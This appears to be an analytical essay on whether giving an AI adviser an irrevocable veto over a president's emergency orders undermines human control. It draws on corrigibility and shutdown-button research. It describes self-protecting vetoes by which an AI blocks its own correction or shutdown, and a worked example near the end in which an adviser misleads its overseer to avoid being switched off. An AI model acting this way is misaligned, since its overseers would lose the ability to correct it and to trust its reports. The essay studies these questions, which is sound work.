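# Whether an irrevocable AI veto over its principal undermines human control

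## What an AI veto is and what would make it irrevocable

An AI veto is an arrangement under which certain decisions by a person or body, the *principal*, cannot take effect without the consent of an AI system that acts on the principal's behalf. This system is an *AI adviser*, which assesses the principal's proposed decisions and gives an opinion on them. Most advisers, human or machine, cannot block a decision, but a veto gives the AI adviser that power. The veto is *irrevocable* if no human person or body can withdraw it by any recognised procedure.

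Organisations have begun to design AI for government leaders. Boston Global Forum's *BGF Introduces “Boston Areti AI (BAI)” to Assist Heads of State* describes a system that would give a leader daily briefings, simulate policies up to ten years ahead and check major recommendations against human dignity and social stability. AI could also make a bad leader harder to resist. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. An AI adviser with the right to block some of a leader's decisions might prevent a grave abuse or mistake. It would also allow a machine, and the company that builds and updates it, to obstruct an office that voters or a constitution put in charge.

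The proposal breaks with the usual view of how people and AI should share decisions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states a strong version of that view, in which people keep final authority over crucial choices, can always reject or alter what the AI produces, and use AI only as a support tool in high-risk operations. Under a veto, the principal can no longer reject the AI's answer, at least for the decisions the veto covers.

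### Advising, refusing, delaying and blocking

An adviser might hold any of four powers, and human institutions have versions of most of them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the leading AI companies, collects fifty older arrangements for checking decisions. One is the Swedish Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that publishes its opinion of a bill before parliament votes. The council can only *advise*. A government that goes ahead against its opinion breaks no rule, but the public can see that it has done so. Boston Areti AI belongs in this category too, since Boston Global Forum's description of it includes the phrase "never as an authority".

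An AI that only gives advice can still have a lot of influence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI in company decisions, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. So an adviser with no formal power might influence a president more than one with a rarely used veto.

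To *refuse* is to decline to help, which leaves the principal free to act by other means. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector and turn down work it finds morally abhorrent. It favors raising concerns or declining over more drastic intervention. *Treaty-Following AI* applies refusal to relations between states. It describes agents that carry out their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty.

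The power to *delay* can postpone a decision but not prevent it. European consumers have fourteen days to cancel certain purchases, an example Rosenbacke and colleagues include because people who agree quickly are sometimes mistaken. For a government, whether a delay has the same effect as a block depends on how urgent the decision is. A change to the tax code can wait fourteen days, but an order to evacuate a flooding valley is useless after two days.

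An AI holds a veto, the power to *block* a decision, if the decision cannot take effect without the AI's consent, no matter who would carry it out. The Roman tribunes of the plebs had this kind of power, which let them stop the acts of others without running anything themselves.

An AI's refusal differs from a veto because it doesn't stop someone else from doing the task. Suppose a president wants to detain the leaders of a protest movement without charge, and asks the AI adviser to draft the order and compile the names. The adviser refuses. The president gives the job to an aide, or to another company's model, and by evening the police have an order with the same legal force as one the adviser had written. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That is a sensible protection against depending on one provider, but it also means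 a second model will probably be available when the first refuses.

Now suppose the adviser holds a veto over detention orders. The aide can still draft the order and the other model can still compile the names, but the order has no legal force, and police have no authority to act on it, until the adviser consents. Refusing to help is nearly as strong as a veto only when the principal has nobody else to turn to.

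### A president and a countersignature

The example used throughout is a president who agrees that four kinds of emergency order take effect only if an AI adviser countersigns them: detention without charge, use of the army inside the country, suspension of the legislature and postponement of an election. Budgets, appointments and foreign policy don't need the adviser's signature. The adviser cannot issue or amend orders. It receives the text of each order and the president's reasons, and either signs or doesn't.

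An old model for this is Sweden's constitution of 1809, which made a decision of the king void unless a minister also signed it. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the minister was then accountable for the decision. An AI cannot be accountable in the same way, because it does not lose office or face trial, so they hold that the final say cannot belong to a machine. Anyone who wants an AI to countersign has to meet this objection, at least by naming a person who is accountable when the AI wrongly signs or wrongly withholds its signature.

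The wording of the list matters as much as the signature. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which proposes veto bodies for research, gives a sample rule that states both what triggers the veto and what does not. Defence-funded research with a direct application to autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control triggers it, while general work on autonomous systems with no specific evidence of a weapons use does not. The president's list also needs exclusions, because it may otherwise be unclear whether, for example, a quarantine order in an epidemic counts as "detention without charge". If the adviser settles such questions itself, it decides how far its own veto extends. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* also warns against giving a veto to any single official, whose bias or self-interest might decide the matter. That warning may also apply to a single AI model, since it would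 bring the same biases to every order.

An *override* carries out one decision that the adviser blocked but leaves its veto power in force, while *revocation* withdraws the power itself. For example, two thirds of each house of Congress can override the American president's veto of a particular bill, but only a constitutional amendment could abolish the president's veto power. Similarly, an AI's veto could be irrevocable even if its principal could override it every week.

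### How irrevocable is it?

How irrevocable a veto is depends on five questions. The most obvious is who can withdraw it: the president alone, the legislature, a court, the voters, or the *designer*, meaning the company or team that trains, updates and hosts the AI. If the president alone can withdraw it, the veto will last only until the AI blocks an order the president badly wants.

Vetoes also differ in the procedure for revoking them, which might be a letter, a two-thirds vote or a referendum. Some could end without anyone acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues also include in their collection the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it, and a veto could carry the same clause.

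A revocable veto can be irrevocable in practice if revoking it is too slow, expensive or disruptive. If repeal takes eighteen months, nobody can revoke the veto during a three-week emergency. But the delay also protects the country from a president who wants the veto gone tonight, so it is hard to call it simply a fault. Removing the adviser disrupts whatever depends on it.

The last question is whether the veto covers its own removal. A *self-protecting veto* covers any decision to change, replace or switch off the AI that holds it. A drafter could create one by accident. If the president's list included "orders altering the emergency-powers law", and the veto was set out in that law, the order withdrawing the veto would need the adviser's signature. The answers to the other four questions would then hold only as long as the adviser agreed.

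Existing law gives drafters little to copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt running systems, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez argues that providing a button is the easy part and that the rules rarely specify who may press it and on what evidence.

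A working off switch with a named owner is not enough to make a veto revocable. There must also be a *lapse rule*, which determines whether blocked decisions become permitted, stay blocked, or pass to a human body when the AI is off. If they stay blocked, switching off the president's AI adviser does not revoke the veto, because nobody in the country can then lawfully issue an order on the list.

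### Irrevocable in law, irrevocable in practice

A veto is legally irrevocable when no rule permits anyone to withdraw it, and practically irrevocable when nobody is able to withdraw it. A veto can be irrevocable in one sense but not the other.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how practical irrevocability arises when an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The president's country could be in this position ten years on. The lawyers who used to review emergency orders would have left, and the courts would treat the adviser's signature as proof that an order is lawful. Parliament could repeal the veto by a simple majority at any time, but no party would want to be responsible for the consequences.

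Preparation can prevent this, but it has to come early. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between users and AI agents, treats limiting an agent beforehand, stopping it midway and reversing its actions afterwards as one capacity used at three different times. It finds that users mostly lack this capacity. Actions can be undone only where the designers arranged to keep whatever the reversal needs. In the incidents the paper covers, users who regained control generally did so from outside the system they had been using, through an administrator, a second device or, in one case, the police. For the president's country, the equivalent would be a human review office that stays staffed and keeps its skills in use while the adviser does the daily work.

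The opposite case is a veto that is permanent in law but that somebody can still end. Perez recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to the public one did not return until July 1. If a foreign state's constitution had given one of those models a perpetual veto, that state would have lost its adviser for more than two weeks on the order of the US commerce department.

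Perez also has some evidence on which kind of obstacle is more common. Two language models coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that the study kept. Where someone could have stopped the system and nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems (those that act on their own over many steps). Incident collections over-represent harm, so the 80 per cent figure can't be applied to AI systems in general. Still, an adviser that only signs documents looks more like the first group, so the missing element is more likely to be a person with the authority to withdraw it.

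### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseers without resisting or manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* because they expected capable systems to lack it by default. A system that pursues a goal will usually do worse at it if someone changes the goal or turns the system off, so it has a reason to prevent both. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value, because the system need only stay open to correction if it goes wrong.

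In Askell and Carlsmith's account, a corrigible AI need not always obey. It may disagree strongly and decline to take part, but it does not lie, sabotage or try to escape to avoid being stopped. It owes this only to legitimate overseers, not to a thief who takes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or a faction inside the company that bypasses official procedures. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reported a similar rule in a draft Microsoft code, which bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown.

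The *overseer*, whoever has the authority to correct or shut down the AI, need not be the principal. In the running example, the president is the principal, while the overseer might be a court or the designer. An adviser could therefore block the president's orders every week and still be fully corrigible, as long as it let its overseer retrain it or switch it off. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for AI that helps its owners stay informed, fix their mistakes and remain in effective control of their resources. A veto over the owner is much harder to reconcile with that broader sense.

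### Human control, and control by whom

Corrigibility is a property of the machine, but human control also depends on people. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop and reverse the system, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. Warning or auditing does not count as control. They separate technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. For decisions with irreversible effects, control exists only if someone can step in beforehand.

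Suppose the adviser withholds its signature from a lawful quarantine order. The health minister can detect the problem from the case numbers. To challenge the decision, the minister needs the adviser's reasons and somewhere to contest them. Stopping and reversing the decision requires overriding the adviser or revoking its veto while the epidemic is still small. With an irrevocable veto, this is possible only if an override exists and works fast enough.

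The test gives a different result if the president is the serious problem. If the president orders the opposition detained, the veto may be the only check on that order. *Who May Command?* (2026), from GARP, an association of risk professionals, identifies both dangers: machines that act without human authorisation, and humans who exercise power through machines without constitutional authorisation. A veto guards against the second danger but carries some risk of the first.

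"Human control" can mean control by this principal or control by some accountable human body, and a veto may remove the first but keep the second. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. He lost control of the ship, but people still steered it, and the arrangement was temporary. A veto that parliament can revoke but the president cannot has much the same structure. So does a "treaty AI", described by a commenter under Christiano's essay, that enforces an agreement between two parties. Neither party could be allowed to correct it, which the commenter finds a bit scary, but a judiciary might be allowed to.

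The commenter concedes that this leaves the problem of how to build the judiciary. The president's country has the same problem with its parliament. If the president's party holds every seat, parliament can revoke the veto whenever the president asks, so giving control to an accountable body in practice gives it to the president.

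## Deciding whether the principal needs to be blocked at all

Countries already have ways to stop a president from doing harm, including courts, elections, a free press and officials who refuse certain orders. An AI veto is worth its risks only if AI weakens those checks and no milder measure could make up for the loss.

### What obedient AI takes away

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar begin with the fact that rulers depend on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, for example, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing.

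The report also cites the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The official third in line dismissed the prosecutor the same night. The refusals didn't block the order, but they made it notorious, and Nixon left office less than ten months later.

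If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and followed the leader's instructions, the leader would need far fewer people's cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose their force, because AI could replace the strikers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen without a plot from the start. In one of their scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts allow it. In another, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which takes priority when they conflict.

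A rule for when an AI should block its principal is hard to write, since leaders have legitimate authority and an AI that second-guessed every instruction would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal. An AI may also lack the context to judge, and officials could give it false information about recent events.

The full argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military strategy, and on governments and armies that have replaced most of their people with it. A country whose soldiers are still human keeps much of the check that comes from people being able to refuse or expose an order. But that check can weaken well before it disappears. If a president once needed forty willing people to identify, locate and detain the leaders of a protest movement, and now needs six, the chance that one of them refuses or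 talks to a journalist is much smaller.

### Asking AI agents to obey the law

If the danger is that AI agents will carry out illegal orders, one answer is to build agents that refuse them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, even when their principals tell them otherwise. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that serves their principals and they expect to get away with it.

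Human officials have a personal reason to obey the law because they could go to prison or be sued. An AI henchman's main reason is to keep its principal out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law. An AI warden would not count as a "person" under that law, and if the state is also immune, the prisoner has nobody to sue.

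O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents refuse illegal orders, not that they veto them, but the proposed enforcement would bring refusal closer to a veto. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting might first have to demonstrate that it follows the law, and technical measures could keep agents that would obey illegal orders off large-scale computing infrastructure. If every agent the government is allowed to use refuses illegal orders, and few human staff remain, the president may have nobody else to carry them out.

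The proposal also leaves a gap, because an order can be both abusive and legal. Emergency laws exist to let presidents do things that would otherwise be illegal, and a compliant parliament can widen them. If the law permits detention without charge, a law-following agent might help to detain the opposition. O'Keefe and colleagues reasonably accept this limit because laws enacted by a democracy are a more legitimate standard for AI than values from elsewhere. A veto over *lawful* orders needs some other standard, and anyone who proposes such a veto has to say where that standard comes from. For the president's four emergency orders, the statute that creates the veto could set the standard, for instance by allowing detention only of people whom the order names and connects to a specific violent act.

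### Why advice may fail, and a removable veto too

Advice works by changing the principal's mind, so it works best when the principal lacks a fact and wants to know it. For example, a president about to send troops to the wrong province because of an old map will be grateful for a correction. But a president who wants to jail the opposition already knows this is an abuse, and won't change course because an AI says so.

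Another case is a president who is normally decent. In January, this president would call suspending the legislature unthinkable, but in the week after a bombing, with crowds demanding action, it seems necessary. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes this kind of situation, in which a person's preferences when they act differ from their earlier ones, so they would choose differently if they could decide in advance. His examples include panicking, staying awake and going on spending binges. More information doesn't help much in such cases, because the person had the relevant information all along.

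Changing the available choices might help. In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, the political theorist Jon Elster lists the devices people use against their own passions and changes of preference. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. Private advice does none of these. Public advice can attach a penalty to an option, as the opinions of Sweden's Lagrådet do, but only while the press and the voters can punish the president for choosing it.

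Suppose the adviser has a veto but the president can lift it at any time by signing a letter. A president who wants to suspend the legislature now has to sign two documents instead of one. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, explains why such arrangements are weak. To commit yourself, you must either remove a choice or attach a penalty to it. Hernán Cortés removed a choice when he sank his boats so that his men couldn't retreat from Mexico. A dieter attaches a penalty by authorising their boss to cut their pay by 5 per cent for each kilo gained. Rules are a weaker commitment than sinking boats because the people who make them can usually repeal them.

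Sánchez-Cuenca's example is the American deficit law of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, which was meant to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted some crucial programmes and used accounting tricks. It could also still change the law that was meant to bind it, and it rewrote the schedule of cuts in 1987. In 1991 the deficit was $265 billion.

Still, a removable limit sometimes lasts. Forethought points out that the filibuster, which lets a minority of American senators hold up a bill, has survived even though a simple majority could abolish it. Most American presidents after George Washington also chose not to seek a third term. Leaders may keep such limits because they worry about what their successors would do without them. A veto that the president can lift might therefore restrain a president who expects to hand over power, though it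 offers the least protection against one who doesn't.

Putting the veto out of the president's reach, the natural response, would help it work against a bad president but would also make it dangerous to a good one. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the more autonomy a principal gives a delegate, the more credible the commitment becomes, and the more likely the delegate is to use its power against the principal. A central bank might set interest rates the government hates, and an AI adviser might block orders the country needs.

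### The earlier self and the later self

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses first tells them to ignore his later orders, then orders them to untie him when he is tied to the mast and listening to the Sirens. He is the same man with the same rank both times.

Spinoza sided with the earlier Ulysses, who had ordered his comrades to keep him tied to the mast and who thanked them afterwards. In a passage that Elster quotes at the start of a chapter on constitutions, Spinoza calls a state's fundamental laws the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse a command that breaks those laws are obeying the king. On this view, an AI adviser that blocks the president from suspending the legislature is carrying out what the president decided when calmer.

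But people don't always thank their comrades afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will never consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose them, and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

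In legal form this is close to a self-protecting veto, with the president in the nobleman's place and the AI adviser in the wife's.

Parfit distinguishes the nobleman from Ulysses. The Sirens clouded Ulysses' judgement, just as addiction clouds the judgement of a smoker who has asked a friend never to give them cigarettes and now begs for one, so it is easy to say that neither can cancel the earlier request. The nobleman, however, is sober and sincere. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them, whatever the promise says. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later contrary order. If the general later tells them to disregard the first order and retreat, they should retreat.

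So if the wife thinks her husband's judgement is sound, she can hold him to the document only if she believes she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. In his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and these connections can weaken. If her husband changes enough, she may see the young man she married and the middle-aged man in front of her as two successive selves, and the second can't waive a promise made to the first.

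Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that this argument undermines itself. If the two selves are separate enough that the older man can't release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to sign away the older man's land. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, and may no longer be the self who promised. Beck also suggests that she may now be the young man's widow and not the older man's wife, in which case she can no longer revoke the document.

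*Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) offers a more recent test that doesn't rely on successive selves. It argues that a person has the authority to bind their later self only insofar as their present instruction expresses the values they will still hold later better than their later instruction will. Ulysses passes because under the Sirens' spell he still wants to get home alive, and his earlier instruction serves that wish better than his later one. The nobleman seems to fail if he has really stopped being a socialist. The president's oath to uphold elections binds if the president still values elections and is merely frightened. On this test, it doesn't bind if the president has come to reject them, which is when the public most needs protection. A veto against that president has to rest on other people's rights rather than the president's own earlier will.

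The later self may also have learned something. Parfit describes the middle-aged nobleman as cynical, which makes it easy to side with the young one. But suppose the older man has spent ten years among the peasants and seen that those given land without tools or credit lose it to moneylenders within two harvests. He would ask his wife for the same thing, and he would be right. The president might similarly have discovered that the adviser mistakes quarantines for political detention, or that an insurgency is far larger than anyone believed when the veto began. An outside observer could not tell from the request alone whether the president had learned this or given in to temptation.

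Ulysses' crew could tell when to disobey him because Circe had told him in advance where the danger lay and what it would do to him. Few emergencies can be described so well beforehand. This suggests that an earlier decision should have the most authority over acts that hardly any new fact could justify, such as a president cancelling an election they expect to lose, and less authority over acts whose merits depend on facts nobody has yet, such as sending the army into a flooded city.

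### Self-binding, or binding other people

The story of Ulysses may also be the wrong model for politics. Elster made the model famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster found Seip's claim too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He notes that Ulysses, besides tying himself to the mast, constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

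Sánchez-Cuenca's paper gives two cases that help distinguish binding oneself from binding others. In the first, a religious government writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. The ban binds shopkeepers and later governments, but the government that wrote it gives up nothing it wanted to do. In the second, a government bans subsidies for state companies because it knows it will be tempted to rescue them, so the rule binds the government itself. The AI's veto over the president is like the subsidy ban if the president is likely to issue emergency orders in the years ahead. If the president signs it in their last week in office, it binds only their successors.

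Binding others isn't always wrong. A constitution that stops a majority from jailing a minority can bind the majority against its will. But the veto's supporters must still argue that the people who accept the limit, or their representatives, had the right to impose it. The president's consent in a calm moment is not enough. *Constitutional Precommitment* (2009) describes a similar academic debate, in which the theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits as restrictions that democratic communities impose on themselves. It says most scholars now think Jeremy Waldron's criticism defeated this defence. A vote in parliament or a referendum would therefore matter to whether an AI veto is legitimate.

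### A model of disobedience

Even if nobody intends any abuse, a president may give orders that defeat the president's own purposes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of when disobeying such orders does more good than harm. In the model, a human and a robot (the paper's word for any autonomous system) want the same outcome, but only the human knows what makes an outcome good. The robot has to work it out from the human's orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot either takes it or takes a different one.

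The human in the model makes mistakes. The probability that the human orders a particular action is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is how good the action really is for the human and *β* is how erratic the human is. The human nearly always orders the best action when *β* is close to zero, and orders at random when *β* is very large. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average value of what the robot does minus the average value of what the human ordered, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

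"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of the human, acting on its best estimate of what the human wants given all the orders so far, does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and better unless the human is perfectly rational. The more erratic the human, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because erratic orders contain less information. In the long run, the robot follows an order only if the order was the best choice anyway.

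These results depend on the robot having the right model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features that could matter to the human, and varied how many features the robot knew about. When some were missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Unnecessary extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

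For the president's adviser, the missing feature might be contagion. An adviser that judges detention orders only by their effects on liberty and public order will see no reason to confine ten thousand healthy-looking people to their homes. No weighting of those effects would make the order sensible, so the adviser concludes that the president has made a mistake and blocks the quarantine.

Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeyed its first ten orders, and for each one it worked out whether it would have chosen to obey if that order were the only one it had seen. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always choose to follow a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model lacks something, and in that case the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when its model was missing features, and no worse when it wasn't. They conclude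 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

The model supports a veto less than it may seem to. Its robot can replace a bad order with a better action, but a veto holder can only stop the order, so a veto helps only when doing nothing is better than what the president wants. The model also defines success by the human's own preferences, so a robot that had correctly worked out a would-be dictator's aims would disobey only the orders that served those aims badly. The model therefore applies to a president's mistakes but not to abuses of power.

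More recent work relies less on guessing what the human wants. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, starts from the guide dog, which learns to refuse a command to step into the road when a car is coming. The dog's standing goal of keeping its handler safe outranks the immediate command. For machines, Mirsky draws on a five-step procedure. The system tracks its standing goals, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it and checks whether that plan conflicts with those goals or the command. If it does, the system suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the human.

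The third step, inferring the plan, would matter to a veto over emergency orders. Mirsky imagines a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot proposes another route before they reach it. Similarly, an order that moves troops to the capital for a parade might look harmless until a second order, two weeks later, suspends the legislature. An adviser that examines each order separately would miss the connection.

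The guide dog is also a favourable case, because it can see a car that its handler can't, and the handler would agree with it a minute later. Mirsky's scale of disobedience goes much further. For a system with nearly full autonomy, it includes breaking the limits on the system's own operation, as when a warehouse robot smashes through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The president's adviser would be doing the equivalent if it blocked a budget or an appointment, which are outside its list, because it feared what the president would do next. A veto with a fixed scope has to rule this out, even if that means some abuses aren't blocked.

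### Weighing wrong blocks against abuses

How far a veto should extend depends on how often the president's orders are abusive and on what happens when the adviser wrongly blocks a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of orders are abusive and that each abusive order does 1,000 units of harm. The veto blocks 80 per cent of the abusive orders and 3 per cent of the legitimate ones.

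Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are abusive. The adviser blocks 80 of these and signs the other 20. It also blocks 297 of the 9,900 legitimate orders, so nearly four out of five blocks are mistakes. This happens even though the adviser is right about 97 per cent of the legitimate orders, because legitimate orders greatly outnumber abusive ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. The average gain per order is

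*gain = (share abusive × share caught × harm) − (share legitimate × share wrongly blocked × cost of a wrong block)*

The first part is 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 8 units. If a wrong block does 5 units of harm, perhaps because the president has to resubmit the order with better reasons, the second part is 0.99 × 0.03 × 5, or about 0.15. The veto then has a net benefit of about 7.9 units per order. In an emergency, a wrong block might do 500 units of harm because people die while they wait. The second part rises to 14.85, and the veto has a net loss of about 6.9 units per order.

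| Share of orders that are abusive | Cost of a wrong block | Harm prevented per order | Harm from wrong blocks per order | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 8 | 0.15 | 7.85 |
| 1% | 500 | 8 | 14.85 | −6.85 |
| 10% | 500 | 80 | 13.5 | 66.5 |

If 1 per cent of orders are abusive, the veto breaks even when a wrong block does about 269 units of harm. In the emergency case, where a wrong block does 500 units of harm, an adviser that caught every abuse would prevent 10 units of harm per order instead of 8, but would still cause almost 5 units more than it prevented. Reducing the harm from wrong blocks would help more. If a human body could correct a wrong block within hours, cutting its harm to 50 units, the veto would prevent about 6.5 units more harm per order than it caused, provided that this body didn't also let the abusive orders through.

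The harm prevented should include only what the other checks would have missed. If courts would have stopped half of the blocked abuses in time, the first part of the sum falls from 8 to 4. The loss of human refusal matters a lot to the argument for the same reason. A veto adds less in a country where more officials and soldiers would refuse an abusive order, but it makes just as many mistakes.

The third row of the table matters most for the president, because all four kinds of order on the list are emergency orders, and wrongly blocking those tends to do a lot of harm. If a wrong block does 500 units of harm, the veto is worthwhile only if more than about 1.8 per cent of the orders it covers are abusive. So a drafter should choose kinds of order that are suspicious in themselves. Suspending the legislature probably qualifies, since few honest emergencies require it and a parliament that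 keeps sitting can still pass emergency laws. Postponing an election probably does too, although the list might exempt a short delay to one region's vote after an earthquake.

Using the army inside the country is different because governments often send soldiers to fill sandbags and rescue people from roofs. An adviser that blocks a few per cent of those orders could kill more people than it saves, so the veto should cover armed deployments against civilians but not disaster relief. Detention without charge is somewhere in between. If the veto explicitly excludes quarantine and police can still arrest people on ordinary charges, a wrong block would usually do much less than 500 units of harm.

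## Testing the veto against corrigibility

Restricting the veto to a well-chosen list of orders limits the damage a mistaken adviser can do, but somebody must still be able to correct the adviser. Three versions of the veto treat correction differently. An *outward veto* covers only the four emergency orders, and the president can tell the designer to retrain the adviser or switch it off. A *self-protecting veto* covers those orders plus any order to change, replace or switch off the adviser. A *parliament-revocable veto* also covers just the four emergency orders, but only parliament can withdraw the veto or correct the adviser.

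### Four conditions for a corrigible AI

Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, which means those systems must be corrigible too.

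None of these conditions concerns what the AI does to other people's decisions. An adviser with an outward veto could refuse to sign a detention order, let engineers retrain it, and still meet all four. It would break the rule against manipulation if it used its signature to bargain, for instance by hinting that it would sign if the president postponed the retraining.

The list can also cover an order to stop the adviser. Suppose the adviser malfunctions and the president orders soldiers to cut the power at the data centre that runs it. Using the army inside the country is on the list, so the order needs the adviser's signature. An outward veto therefore has to exempt orders to stop or change the adviser.

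A self-protecting veto takes away the programmers' ability to correct the AI, because every correction now requires the AI's consent. If the AI withholds that consent, it also fails to tolerate correction. Its off switch might still work, but nobody could lawfully press it. A corrigible AI could hold this power, but it would approve every legitimate order to change it, so the power would achieve nothing. Against legitimate overseers, self-protection therefore makes a difference only when the AI is not corrigible, which is when they most need to correct it.

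A drafter might argue that self-protection guards against *illegitimate* changes, since a president who can't get a detention order past the adviser could quietly commission a version that signs everything. The outward veto has no defence against this, but the parliament-revocable veto does, because parliament can change the adviser and the president can't. The adviser can meet all four conditions towards parliament, and when it refuses to sign an order suspending the legislature, it protects the body entitled to correct it. However, the people who actually alter the adviser work for the designer, so parliament's authority has effect only if the designer must carry out its instructions.

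### Why a shutdown button is hard to build

Soares and colleagues also looked for a goal that would make an AI respond properly to a single shutdown button. The AI would do its normal work until someone pressed the button, then shut down. It would have no reason to cause or prevent the press, and any system it built would also obey the button.

The obvious design gives the AI adviser one score for its work and another for shutting down when its overseer presses a button. Suppose the adviser expects 10 units from carrying on and 4 from shutting down. If it reports honestly on its performance, there is an even chance that the overseer will press the button, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 units. A misleading report would reduce the value of its work by 1 unit but cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent, so the adviser misleads its overseer because it then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5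 units.

Raising the shutdown score to 20 reverses the fault, because the adviser now gains by getting itself switched off. Honest reporting is worth 15 units, while giving up 1 unit of work to make a press 90 per cent likely is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The adviser might therefore block harmless orders until somebody switched it off. Soares and colleagues prove that the same two problems arise whenever the shutdown score is too low or too high.

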